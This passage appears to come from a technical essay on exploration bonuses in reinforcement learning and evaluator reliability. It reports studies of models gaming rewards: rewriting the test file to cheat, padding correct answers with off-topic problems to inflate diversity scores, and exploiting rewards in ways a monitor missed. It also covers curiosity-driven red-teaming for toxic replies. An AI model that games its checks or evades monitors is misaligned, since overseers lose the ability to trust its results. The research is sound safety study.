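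The theorem also assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning no course of action that leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Then, for a strongly optimal agent, any given event with probability 1 either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that after some point the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to bring it about with any fixed chance of success. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent either gets destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that loses this ability incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world that cannot destroy itself has lost a great deal of ordinary ability. For a weakly optimal agent, any given event either happens or stops being regularly accessible.

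The proof has two steps. Take any plan, such as jumping down the cellar stairs, and suppose the agent tries it only a thousand times and then never again. There is a possible environment that matches everything the agent has seen so far but in which try number 1,001 brings maximal reward forever. An agent that is guaranteed to do well in every environment can't ignore this one, so it has to keep trying every plan, infinitely often. And if each try has at least a chance p of destroying the agent, the probability of surviving n tries is at most

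(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1 per cent, that is 37 per cent after 100 tries and about 0.004 per cent after 1,000.

The guarantee offers little reassurance because it compares the agent with the best it could do from its current state. An agent at the bottom of the stairs with no working legs therefore counts as optimal if nothing could do better from there.

The theorem implies that a designer can't both guarantee that an agent will be optimal in every possible environment and keep it from ever trying something fatal. It doesn't imply that a novelty bonus will destroy a robot, because ordinary robots have no such guarantee and many bonuses fade as behaviour becomes familiar. The line of cells has the same conflict on a small scale. A robot that stops at cell 5 may be missing something better at cell 6, and it can find out only by taking the risk.

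Wendl and colleagues can prove that SOOPER converges to the best policy within its safety limits because their assumptions exclude most environments. If the engineers know how quickly danger can increase, they can rule out an environment in which a thousand jumps end badly and the next one turns out very well. They are then relying on prior knowledge instead of exploration, so the agent's safety depends on that knowledge being correct.

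An agent can also decide for itself that exploring isn't worth it. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. At the start, trying the second action once raises the expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. After a failed try at step 100, the expected value of another try is at most 0.46, so the agent does better to stop. The agent isn't asymptotically optimal, because it may miss a reward that would have arrived at step 101, but Cohen and colleagues consider its choice reasonable.

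They also propose an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a trusted mentor. Mentee hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from watching the mentor act. They prove that Mentee's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that it asks for help less and less. They tested it in a simulated 10-by-10 grid where each square had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap. An agent that fell into a trap lost 30 points on every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over control on about 7 per cent of steps and did better than both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

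Mentee learns only from what its mentor is willing to try, so a cautious mentor leaves much of the environment unexplored. The proof also covers only the exploration. When Mentee acts by itself, a wrong inference from the mentor's behaviour can still lead it into a trap.

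## Exploring with a separate model and filtering what it finds

Cohen and colleagues' Mentee leaves exploration to a human mentor, but developers can also leave it to a second model that they never intend to release. Supporters of this approach think a novelty bonus is dangerous mainly because it changes the model that people will use. They would give the bonus to a separate explorer and let the deployed model learn only from the explorer's good results. For example, a simulated kitchen robot might try hundreds of ways to clear a table while a program discards the bad recordings. The household robot would then train on the rest without earning a bonus for novelty.

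Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, separated exploring from training the final network in Go-Explore, a method for video games and robots. In the first phase, a program keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, resets the simulator to one of them, acts at random from there and stores the best route to anything new. In the second phase, a neural network learns to imitate the stored routes, with random disturbances added so that it can cope with surprises. An earlier version, *Go-Explore* (2019), used no neural network for exploring, so there was no exploring model to deploy. In the 2020 paper, the trained network averaged 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge, against 11,618 for the best earlier method. It also succeeded in 99 per cent of trials in a simulation where a robot arm had to put an object on a chosen shelf. An agent that received a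 count bonus directly earned no reward for that task in a billion frames of training.

### How Exploration-Distillation works

*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (Punjwani and Goldblum, 2026) applies the same division to language models that learn from a program that checks their answers. The method is called Exploration-Distillation. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. The explorer and the student start as copies of the same model.

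For each answer, the explorer earns

c + λ · n · [1 if c = 1, otherwise 0] + l

where c is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, n is the novelty and l is a penalty between −1 and 0 for answers that come close to the length limit. A correct answer earns at least 0 and an incorrect one at most −1, so no amount of novelty can make a wrong answer pay better than a right one. This is a gate on correctness. When the researchers paid the bonus for wrong answers too, training became unstable, because the model could earn more by writing novel garbage.

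The novelty n comes from random network distillation. The predictor's input is the language model's internal activations, taken at three depths and averaged over the whole answer. An answer counts as new if its activations are unlike those of the explorer's earlier answers on which the predictor has trained. There is no KL penalty, and nothing else in the reward keeps the explorer close to its starting point.

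A round has five steps:

1. Train one or more explorers on the reward above.
2. Keep an answer only if its final result is correct, it finishes within the length limit and it doesn't get stuck repeating itself.
3. From what remains, keep the shortest answer to each problem, up to 500 answers in total.
4. Train the student to imitate these answers, going through them twice, and then give it ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward for correctness alone.
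5. Start the next round's explorers and student from this student.

Exploration runs for four rounds, each using a different set of problems. The bonus weight λ falls from 0.75 in the first round to 0.5, 0.35 and 0.25 in the later ones, so the explorers search hardest early, while many solutions are still undiscovered.

### Results in mathematics

Punjwani and Goldblum tested the method on three small models, using five sets of mathematics problems. Their main comparison was DAPO, a variant of GRPO that lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. Each method got 300 updates of reinforcement learning, with 16 attempts at each of four problems per update. Exploration-Distillation spent 200 of them on explorers and only 100 on the student. The figures are the percentages of problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of 64 attempts:

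| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 / 73.8 | 61.1 / 79.9 | 28.0 / 56.5 |
| DAPO | 45.6 / 74.6 | 62.6 / 81.1 | 29.6 / 60.1 |
| DAPO with novelty bonus | 45.1 / 74.4 | 62.2 / 80.8 | 29.2 / 59.2 |
| DAPO with 1,200 updates | 47.3 / 76.2 | 63.6 / 82.8 | 30.9 / 62.4 |
| Exploration-Distillation, one round | 48.9 / 77.8 | 64.7 / 84.5 | 32.2 / 64.6 |
| Exploration-Distillation, several rounds | 51.8 / 83.0 | 66.5 / 87.6 | 34.8 / 72.6 |

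Success on single attempts fell by about half a point when the model being trained received the bonus directly. When a separate explorer received the bonus at the same weight, single-attempt success rose by two to three points after one round, more than DAPO achieved with four times the updates. Success over 64 attempts also rose, whereas ordinary training often narrows what a model can solve. The smallest model's answers contained about 40 per cent more distinct approaches than before training, as counted by a classifier that groups solutions by approach, while DAPO alone slightly reduced the number.

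Both the filter and the student's own reinforcement learning seem to matter. On one set of competition problems, the smallest model scored 52.8 per cent with the full procedure, 49.8 without the filter and 49.8 without the final reinforcement learning, compared with 50.1 for DAPO. The set has only 30 problems, so a difference of 0.3 points means little, but a three-point gap is less likely to be chance. The choice of novelty bonus mattered less, since average scores with two other bonuses were at most 1.6 points lower and still above DAPO's.

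It is less clear how much of the gain comes from novelty. The method also filters answers, restarts training from a fresh copy and picks short solutions, and any of these might help on its own. Training an explorer with λ set to zero and everything else unchanged would separate the effect of novelty from the rest.

### Damage that the reward cannot detect

The researchers also tested general knowledge, logic puzzles and instruction following, which the mathematics reward does not cover. Models that received the bonus directly scored below their starting level on these tests, even though their mathematics had improved. Punjwani and Goldblum describe the drops as modest at this scale but speculate that they could become much larger in longer, larger runs. The students in Exploration-Distillation avoided the drops.

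They explain that the reward depends on only a small part of what the model knows and does. If exploration makes the model worse at algebra, the reward falls and later training repairs the damage. If it makes the model forget some history, the reward stays the same, so later training doesn't restore that knowledge. They point out that a language model could forget most of Wikipedia and still score well. Similarly, a kitchen robot scored only on clearing tables could lose its habit of stopping when a child walks in, if no child appears during training.

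This danger differs from the one in the argument about unfamiliar behaviour, where the evaluator misjudges something new that the agent does. Here, the evaluator may judge every new solution correctly while an old ability that it doesn't test deteriorates. The separate explorer helps because it passes the student only the text of a few hundred short, correct answers, not its altered parameters.

However, some of the protection may come from the student's training settings. Its reinforcement learning used a fifth of the learning rate that the explorer and DAPO used, and a third as many updates as DAPO. A model usually forgets less when training changes it less. A fairer comparison would run DAPO with the bonus at the student's learning rate and number of updates.

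These experiments also measured capability, not safety. They did not test, for example, whether a model still refuses dangerous requests or whether it deceives its users. The researchers' reasoning implies that a mathematics reward would miss damage to those habits too. The closest measurement was whether a model's written reasoning supports its final answer. The novelty bonus typically weakened that support in the explorers, though the effect was mild by the last round and largely absent in the students.

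Other methods separate exploration less completely. *R2PO* (2026) adds a small component that varies the model's attempts during training but is not used in deployment. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026) uses instructions in the prompt to make the model explore, then trains the same model to reproduce its correct answers without the instructions. In a preliminary run without the correctness check, the result was 12.9 per cent below DAPO. These methods need less compute than training a second model, but exploration and deployment share the same parameters, so they lack the barrier that Punjwani and Goldblum rely on.

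### What gets through the filter

The filter is also an evaluator with a tested range. Comparing a final answer with a known number is about as reliable as an evaluator can be, but it doesn't check the reasoning. Outside mathematics, the gaps are wider. In some of the routes that Ecoffet and colleagues collected for the robot arm, the arm put the object gently on the shelf, and in others it threw the object there. Both counted as successes because the reward depended only on where the object ended up, so the same filter would work poorly for fragile objects.

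An explorer also fails more often, which raises the share of bad solutions among those the filter accepts. Suppose a filter accepts every good solution and 2 per cent of bad ones. If a model succeeds half the time, about 2 per cent of the accepted solutions are bad, or 10 in a set of 500. If an explorer succeeds only one time in five, the same filter produces a set in which 7.4 per cent are bad, or 37 in 500. If the filter also wrongly accepts unfamiliar failures more often, the share is higher still. Keeping the shortest accepted answer could raise it further, because a cheat is often shorter than an honest solution.

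A model can learn to cheat from training data that contains only a few examples of cheating. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave language models an arithmetic puzzle together with the file that tests the answer, so a model could either solve the puzzle or rewrite the test. They collected about 16,000 solutions from a stronger model and kept those that passed, of which about 1.2 per cent were cheats. Six of eight smaller models had not learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, but several of those six did when they were trained to imitate the filtered solutions first. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, ended up cheating on 96 per cent of puzzles, while Llama3.1-8B still almost never cheated.

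The sequence of filtering, imitation and reinforcement learning is the same as in Exploration-Distillation, but without a novelty bonus. The important difference is in the last stage, where Khalifa and colleagues kept rewarding anything that passed the test, so cheating spread. In Punjwani and Goldblum's mathematics training, the model cannot rewrite the check, so bad habits that lead to wrong answers should disappear, though those that don't affect the answer could persist.

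Stricter filtering may not catch every exploit either. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports that after researchers filtered out the exploits a monitor had detected, models still exploited the reward, almost always in ways the monitor could not detect.

A trait might even pass through examples that look harmless to any reader. In experiments on subliminal learning, a model told to love some animal writes lists of numbers, a filter removes everything except the numbers, and a student model trained on them sometimes comes to favour the same animal. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect fragile. In one setup, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 9 to 50 per cent, but reached only about 13 per cent when the researchers removed the opening instruction used in training.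 The effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters instead of a small add-on. Hidden transfer is therefore possible, but it looks less pressing than ordinary mistakes by the filter.

### New behaviour in the deployed model

The deployed model's behaviour becomes less familiar even with a perfect filter, because the student is meant to learn the explorer's discoveries. By the fourth round, the students' solutions were nearly as varied in approach as the explorers'. Developers who tested a safety filter on the original model's answers would have to test it again on the student's. An undesirable habit that the filter accepts in the first round can also persist, because every later explorer starts from a student that learned it.

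*TREK* (2026) limits this drift by passing on only verified solutions that are close to what the student already produces. These are more likely to fall within the range where the developers tested their evaluators. But the student doesn't learn the most unusual solutions, which may be what the developers were looking for.

An explorer also becomes less useful if it explores too wildly. With a bonus weight of 2, the smallest model's explorer gave an average of 23.6 different final answers to each competition problem, although each problem has only one right answer. The student trained on this explorer's filtered solutions still did better in mathematics than the base model, but its answers were less varied than the base model's. Punjwani and Goldblum got the best results at a weight of about 0.5.

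The separation gives overseers one practical advantage. In a four-round run, the explorers' updates draw on 12,800 attempts, but at most 2,000 answers can reach the student. People could read those answers, or at least a good sample, before the student learns from them. They could reject solutions that have a correct result but bad reasoning, and use the rest to test other evaluators on behaviour that is new to those evaluators. Punjwani and Goldblum's filter is fully automatic.

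### Harm before the filter runs

A mathematics solution has no effect until someone uses it, but an explorer with tools can cause harm while it explores. If it deletes files, sends emails or breaks dishes by pulling a real tablecloth, discarding the recording afterwards doesn't undo the damage. This is true even if the developers never planned to deploy the model.

For this reason, containment has to start during training. OpenAI's November 2026 statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, includes keeping models in sandboxed environments, closed off from outside systems, during research. The company had already ended internet access for frontier models in training after a series of incidents, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026). An explorer needs such containment more than most models do because its reward favours unusual actions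 and, in Exploration-Distillation, it has no KL penalty to restrain it. Developers could also confine the explorer to a safe set, but it would then find only behaviour within that set.

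## How much accuracy evaluators lose on unfamiliar behaviour

In the invented kitchen example, the reward model misjudged 5 per cent of attempts by hand and 45 per cent of attempts with the tablecloth. The argument against diversity pressure has four premises, one of which is that real evaluators also make more errors on less familiar behaviour.

Researchers have measured the accuracy of reward models, AI judges and safety classifiers on unfamiliar behaviour. Most found that accuracy fell, but the size of the drop depends heavily on what the evaluator has to judge.

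### Answers outside a reward model's data

To measure the loss, researchers need to identify which behaviour is unfamiliar to the evaluator. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to do this for language models. Developers usually make a reward model by replacing a language model's last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a score. Dai and colleagues kept both layers, training one to score answers and the other to predict the text of the answers in the comparison data. The prediction layer can then estimate p(a|s), the probability that token a would follow the text s in that data.

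In theory, a token is supported if p(a|s), its probability given the preceding text, is above zero. A neural network never outputs exactly zero, so the practical cut-off is 1 in 10,000. A single unsupported token marks the whole answer as unsupported, because everything after it continues from text unlike the reward model's data.

They then collected the answers that a language model gave during ordinary reinforcement learning and paired each with the starting model's answer to the same prompt. For each pair, they checked whether the reward model preferred the same answer as a larger "gold" model. The gold model had learned from 57,000 comparisons in a public dataset, and the reward model from the gold model's own labels on 30,000. Three runs gave these rates of agreement:

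| Run | Supported answers | Unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.91% | 58.10% |
| 2 | 71.56% | 62.25% |
| 3 | 74.81% | 59.01% |

On average, agreement fell from 74 to 60 per cent. Chance agreement would be 50 per cent, so the reward model lost about three fifths of its advantage over chance. On supported answers it did about as well as on its held-out test data, so the usual test did not reveal the loss.

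Unsupported answers also became more common as training went on, although the reward included no bonus for novelty. Such a bonus would presumably speed this up. If it raised the share of unsupported answers from 20 to 60 per cent, the reward model's overall error would rise from about 29 to 34 per cent at the average rates above. The harm can be greater than the average error suggests, because training favours the answers that the reward model overrates.

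Part of the drop may come from length. A longer answer is more likely to contain an unsupported token. If each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsupported, a 100-token answer contains at least one about 10 per cent of the time, and a 500-token answer about 39 per cent. In the ordinary runs, answers grew towards the maximum length, and reward models often misjudge long answers anyway. Comparing supported and unsupported answers of equal length would separate the effect of length from that of unsupported tokens.

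The gold model is also a stand-in for human judgment. It learned from the same public dataset, so answers that are unfamiliar to the reward model may be unfamiliar to the gold model too. Either model could be wrong when they disagree. If they make the same mistake, it counts as agreement and overstates the reward model's accuracy. The drop could be larger or smaller if it were measured against people's judgments.

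### Penalising unsupported tokens

Dai and colleagues' remedy, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization, resembles the offline methods that subtract a novelty bonus. It changes how training estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after adding token a to the text s. The standard rule for updating that estimate, the Bellman operator, is

Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

where s′ is the text after the new token and the average runs over the policy's next choices a′. The modified operator applies this rule only when the token is supported. Otherwise it sets

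Q(s, a) ← Q_min

where Q_min is no higher than the worst total reward possible. An unsupported token then counts as the worst available choice, however highly the reward model scores the finished answer. Once the policy has stopped using such tokens, the estimates for all the others are the same as under the standard rule. Dai and colleagues prove that the policy keeps improving until it is the best one that uses only supported tokens.

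The gold model's score kept rising under this new method but eventually fell under most of the alternatives. In a further test, GPT-4o was used in place of human judges to compare each trained model with the starting model. The model trained with the ordinary method won 50.8 per cent of comparisons halfway through training and 46.8 per cent at the end. The model trained with the new method won 57.5 per cent halfway through and 61.5 per cent at the end.

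The new method also moved further from the starting model, measured by KL divergence, without losing real quality, while runs with a KL penalty lost quality at shorter distances. Distance from the starting model was therefore a poor guide to where the reward model failed. This matters for the kitchen calculation, which treated behaviour that was rare for the original robot as unfamiliar to the evaluator. A policy can move far from the starting model and still behave in ways that the reward model's data cover, or move only slightly and behave in ways that the data don't cover.

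The token test can also miss an unfamiliar plan written in ordinary words, because each word may be likely enough given the words before it.

### Why more data may not help

Ackermann and colleagues prove that when the answers shift and the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, developers generally cannot restore the lost accuracy by paying for more comparisons of the same kind.

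A hypothetical example shows why both conditions matter. Suppose users prefer longer answers up to 400 words and shorter ones beyond that, but a reward model can only score length along a straight line. Nearly all of the starting model's answers are under 300 words, so the best-fitting line slopes upwards and ranks almost every pair of them correctly. If training then produces answers of 600 to 800 words, the reward model ranks every pair of those in the wrong order. Statisticians call such an estimate inconsistent, because no amount of data from the starting model brings it to the best value for the new answers. With unlimited data, a more flexible reward model could learn the curve from the few long answers. The straight line would also be adequate if answer lengths had not shifted.

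In this example, the reward model goes from almost always right to always wrong within a few hundred words, so error does not always grow gradually with distance from the tested range.

Ackermann and colleagues produced a similar failure in a toy task, where an agent picks a point on a plane and a very small network learns the reward. As the agent moved away from its starting region, the network's rankings became less accurate, and the true reward rose and then fell. Refitting the network to the old comparisons, giving more weight to those relevant to the agent's current choices, restored its accuracy. After three rounds, the agent's policy was close to the best one.

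Reweighting can only work where the old data overlap with the new behaviour. For example, extra weight can tilt the line downwards only if some of the old comparisons involve answers of 600 to 800 words. Ackermann and colleagues note that language models formally meet this requirement, because they give every possible text a probability above zero. But their dataset held only about 557,000 answers, so a kind of answer that the starting model gave once in ten million attempts had about a 5 per cent chance of appearing in it, and wholly new behaviour would be missing.

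Their language-model experiments hardly tested the reweighting. Large weights make the estimates unstable, so the researchers raised each one to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of 900 into about 1.007. They also moved the KL penalty's reference point to a more recent policy each time they refitted the reward model. On a summarisation task, summaries from ordinary training won 59.6 per cent of comparisons with reference summaries. Moving the reference point while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5 per cent, and the full method with three rounds reached 71.7 per cent. These are single runs, but about two thirds of the gain came from moving the reference point alone. I think the original reward model remained useful some way beyond the region where the KL penalty normally keeps the policy.

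### AI judges of new ideas

Language models now often judge whether research ideas are new, both to compare idea-generating systems and to pick out the best ideas inside them. In June, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, compared such judges with human experts. They reconstructed the research questions behind published computer science papers, gave GPT-5.5 the earlier work that each question had grown out of, and had it write five questions of its own. In 50 cases, two AI judges and two experts assessed which question was less obvious:

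| | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |

The experts found many of GPT-5.5's questions narrow. They agreed with each other in 60 per cent of cases, and with the AI judges in only 22 to 40 per cent.

GPT-5.5 won whenever the best of its five questions outscored the authors' single one, so an AI judge that gave scores at random would favour GPT-5.5 about 83 per cent of the time, ignoring ties. The AI judges may therefore have been unable to tell the questions apart, rather than biased towards machine-written ones. Either way, their verdicts were a poor guide to the experts'. But the experts themselves disagreed in two cases out of five, so it is hard to say how many of the judges' verdicts were errors.

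*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, October 2026) examined whether how well a judge rates human-written ideas predicts how well it rates generated ones. The researchers took the human-written ideas from submissions to a major machine-learning conference. They kept the top submissions whose originality most reviewers praised and none disputed, and the bottom submissions whose originality most reviewers disputed and none praised. They added ideas generated by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and assumed that each was less novel than the best human ones.

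When six AI judges had to pick the more novel of two ideas, they were generally less accurate if one of the ideas was generated rather than written by a human. They also became more sensitive to the prompt's wording. One version of the prompt mentioned that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. Removing that statement lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by about 7 points on human-written pairs and by 52.6 points on pairs with a generated idea. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on human-written pairs changed by 21 points. A developer who tested both models only on human-written pairs would have concluded that GPT-5.4 was less sensitive to wording, but it was the more sensitive of the two when a pair included a generated idea. Letting judges search earlier papers or reason for longer helped little.

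When the judges instead had to decide whether a single idea was novel enough for a top conference, the three Claude models were about 8 points more accurate with generated ideas included, and the three GPT models were 0 to 4 points more accurate. Unfamiliar material therefore does not always lower an evaluator's accuracy, even when the judges and ideas are the same as in a task where it does.

These accuracy figures depend on the assumption about the generated ideas, which raises the score of a judge that rejects nearly everything. Sternlicht and colleagues had a professor check 30 pairs, including 25 that the best judge had got wrong, and the professor chose the human idea every time. The sensitivity to wording doesn't depend on the assumption, because opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right. GPT-5.4 changed its verdict on 55.8 per cent of the pairs when the wording changed.

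### False alarms in a search for novelty

A safety filter can also fail on unfamiliar text by flagging something harmless. *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) may include an example. It describes training a small model to look for new prompts that draw toxic replies from a version of Llama 2, whose developers had reported no toxic replies on a standard test. The small model found 196 prompts whose replies a classifier labelled toxic.

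The paper's table of examples includes a reply rated 94 per cent likely to be toxic, in which the chatbot mistakes the user for a language model and explains that becoming a doctor is not realistic. Another reply, rated 88 per cent, says that a Chinese cook has no personal life, and one rated 85 per cent says that children cannot do anything for their parents. These seem odd but harmless to me, though some people might find the one about the cook demeaning. That is my inference from the table; Hong and colleagues count the replies as successes.

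If this reading is right, some of the replies the tester found were the classifier's mistakes. The classifier was trained on examples of veiled hate speech, and flat statements about what some group of people cannot do may resemble them. A handful of replies is too few to show how many of the 196 were false alarms, and both the chatbot and the classifier are now several generations old. But any search for high scores among unfamiliar behaviour will tend to find cases that were scored too high.

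### A judge that stayed accurate

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports a judge that stayed accurate while the model it was training changed. The judge, built on a language model with 27 billion parameters, reads a solution to a mathematics problem and gives the probability that the final answer is correct. The researchers adjusted these probabilities using 1,024 labelled solutions from four other models, so that, for example, about 80 per cent of solutions scored 0.8 would be correct. They then froze the judge and used its probabilities as the only reward for training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B.

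They also checked the judge's scores for all 25,600 solutions produced during training against the answer key, which neither the judge nor the small model saw. They sorted the solutions into ten bands by score. The gap between a band's mean score and its share of correct answers averaged 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge that used the same underlying model's ordinary next-token probabilities. The better judge's mean score stayed 4 to 6 points below the true success rate throughout, so there was no sign that the small model was learning to exploit it. On a standard test, the small model's accuracy rose from 72.2 to 76.8 per cent, while a model trained on the answer key reached 76.9.

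However, the small model had probably not changed much. Agnihotri and Kapoor give no KL divergence, but the model received 100 updates, gained under five points, and lengthened its average test solution from 837 to 1,056 tokens. Training on the answer key lengthened solutions by about the same amount, so the extra length was probably not a trick to fool the judge. The model also had no diversity bonus pushing it towards strange solutions.

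Other conditions favoured the judge. It had about 15 times as many parameters as the model it judged, whereas the reward models in Dai and colleagues' main experiments were smaller than the model they scored. It also judged whether mathematics answers were right, which is easier than judging whether people will like a reply. The evidence comes from one run in one subject, and the researchers work for the company that built the judge.

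Harder problems reduced the judge's accuracy. In a second experiment, the small model trained only on 1,758 problems that it had mostly failed at the start. The judge gave its solutions an average 0.28 probability of being correct, but only 17 per cent were. The small model's drift does not seem to have caused this, because the judge accepted a steady 9 to 10 per cent of wrong solutions throughout training. The judge was also less reliable on computer code than on mathematics. Among other models' answers that it initially scored above 0.9, 74 per cent were right in code and 87 per cent in mathematics. For this judge, unfamiliar tasks seem to have been a bigger problem than new answers to familiar ones. A diversity bonus mostly changes the answers, so the result is mildly reassuring about bonuses in mathematics.

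### The measurement that would settle it

Dai and colleagues compared two groups of answers, supported and unsupported, in runs without a bonus. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same tasks with the same evaluator and give only one of them a diversity bonus. They would save answers throughout training, sort them by distance from the evaluator's own data, and have people judge a sample at each distance. Plotting the evaluator's error against distance for both copies would show how fast error grows and whether the diversity bonus makes it worse.

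If both curves rise and coincide, the bonus does damage only by moving the model further from familiar behaviour, and developers could limit that distance. If the curve with the bonus is higher at the same distance, the bonus is also steering the model towards the evaluator's weak spots, and limiting distance would not be enough. If both curves are flat, that evaluator does not lose accuracy on unfamiliar behaviour, contrary to the premise.

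Choosing how to measure distance is the difficult part. KL divergence from the starting model was a poor predictor of failure in Dai and colleagues' tests. Similarity between numerical representations of text can mislead too. The experts consulted by Sinhahajari and colleagues thought GPT-5.5's questions stayed too close to the earlier papers, yet by that measure the authors' own questions were closer still. Researchers would do well to try several distance measures and see which predicts error, comparing answers of similar length and difficulty.

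To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in error from 25 to 30 per cent, researchers would need about 1,250 human judgments in each group, or a manageable 12,500 for two models at five distances. They would need almost none for mathematics, because Agnihotri and Kapoor already check every training solution against the answer key. Repeating that run with a novelty bonus and recording the distances would produce the plot.

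## Whether diversity bonuses increase or reduce reward hacking

An evaluator's errors on unfamiliar answers do the most harm when a model learns to exploit them during training. Several groups have trained models with a diversity bonus and recorded what the models did. This tests whether models learn to exploit such errors more directly than measuring the evaluator's accuracy does. The results conflict, partly because people use "reward hacking" for different failures.

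Suppose the kitchen robot earns a bonus for varied recordings. It could game the diversity measure by clearing the table as usual and then waving its arms differently each time. It could game the task evaluator by dropping flour on the dish rack to trigger the scale. Or it could try so many odd ways of carrying plates that it breaks more of them, which is a loss of quality. A working evaluator will give a lower score for broken plates, but gaming is harder to notice because the scores stay high.

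### Correct answers with irrelevant text attached

The clearest case of gaming comes from Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*. Their method, DQO, converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures the volume that a group of embeddings spans. For two answers, the square of that volume is

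1 − s²

where s is the similarity of the two embeddings, with 1 for identical answers and 0 for unrelated ones. A similarity of 0.9 gives 0.19, and a similarity of 0.1 gives 0.99. Training adds the logarithm of this number, times a weight, to the reward.

The researchers chose volume because a model can score well on a simpler measure, the average distance between answers, without much variety. Suppose a model makes four travel recommendations, naming each of two very different cities twice. If the distance between the two cities is 1, the average over the six pairs is 0.67. Four different cities, each 0.6 from the others, average only 0.6. The first group has zero volume because it contains duplicates. In a test with 100 recommendations, a model trained on reward alone named Tokyo 97 times. With average distance as the bonus, two American cities accounted for 85 recommendations. With volume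 as the bonus, the model named eleven cities, though Budapest still came up 45 times.

The better measure did not prevent gaming. Chen and colleagues trained a small model on school mathematics problems, rewarding it for correct final answers. The model learned to answer correctly and then keep writing. For example, when asked how many coins a girl had, it correctly answered 110, then posed itself an unrelated problem about powers of 5 and started solving it. The answer passed the check, and the extra text made the response look different from the others in its group.

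The researchers then multiplied the diversity term by the similarity between the question and the answer, so that off-topic text would receive a smaller bonus, but the padding continued. After correctly working out how many hours Bobby spent on lunches and breaks, the model added a problem about walking Bobby's dog, which wasn't in the question, and solved that too.

Padding can earn a model more reward than trying a new method. Suppose a model's usual method is right 90 per cent of the time. A new method adds 0.3 to its diversity score but is right only 80 per cent of the time, so the total goes from 0.9 to 1.1. Adding a random paragraph after the usual solution might add 0.5 to diversity without reducing accuracy, for a total of 1.4. Varying the part that the evaluator checks risks losing reward, so models tend to vary the parts it doesn't check. In a chat model, this might produce harmless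 rambling, but a robot scored only on whether the table is clear could leave the knives somewhere dangerous.

Chen and colleagues did not see the padding when they used a reward model that read the whole answer. With that reward model, DQO solved 76.3 per cent of the mathematics problems in one attempt, against 76.8 per cent without the diversity term, and 91.2 per cent in at least one of ten attempts, against 87.9 per cent. The term therefore made answers more varied with little loss of accuracy on a single attempt. Both results measure correctness, which the reward model does not control.

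The evidence on other tasks is weaker. For instruction following, summaries and stories, the same reward model that trained the language model also scored its quality, so the scores would not have revealed any flaw in the reward model that the language model had learned to exploit. The researchers also asked people which model's answers to 18 prompts were more diverse, and these raters gave DQO an average preference of 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1. They were not asked which answers were better.

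The same paper also gives examples of a plain loss of quality. The logarithm falls without limit as two answers become identical, so DQO adds a constant γ to each answer's similarity with itself. For two answers with similarity s, 1 − s² becomes (1 + γ)² − s². Reducing s from 0.9 to 0.1 raises the logarithm by 0.22 at the normal setting of γ = 1, and by 1.10, about five times as much, at γ = 0.1. On instruction following, lowering γ to 0.1 made the answers much more varied but nearly halved the average reward, from 6.56 to 3.44. On the mathematics problems, with the diversity weight set at twice its usual value, the same change in γ cut single-attempt success from 76.7 to 63.5 per cent. Developers would notice both failures, because both lowered the evaluator's scores.

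### How gates and caps change the ranking

A gate pays the bonus only for answers that pass a check, while a cap limits the size of the bonus. In this invented example, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the bonus is twice the diversity score:

| Answer | Diversity | No safeguard | Bonus capped at 0.5 | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and right | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Unusual and right | 0.7 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
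| Unusual and wrong | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0 |

Without a safeguard, the wrong answer scores higher than the ordinary right one, but with either safeguard it scores lowest. The cap also removes most of the reward for being unusual and right, whereas the gate keeps all of it. Neither safeguard would detect the padding in Chen and colleagues' experiment, because the padded answers were correct. An ordinary right answer with enough irrelevant text to bring its diversity to 0.9 would score 2.8 under the gate, more than any other answer.

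Hu and colleagues use both safeguards in their method, DIVER. They measure diversity by how little an answer's wording overlaps with the other answers in its group, or by the share of its formulas that appear in no other answer. They cap this score at 0.65 and multiply it by a weight that starts at 0.1 and falls during training. Only correct answers receive the resulting bonus, which is at most 0.065.

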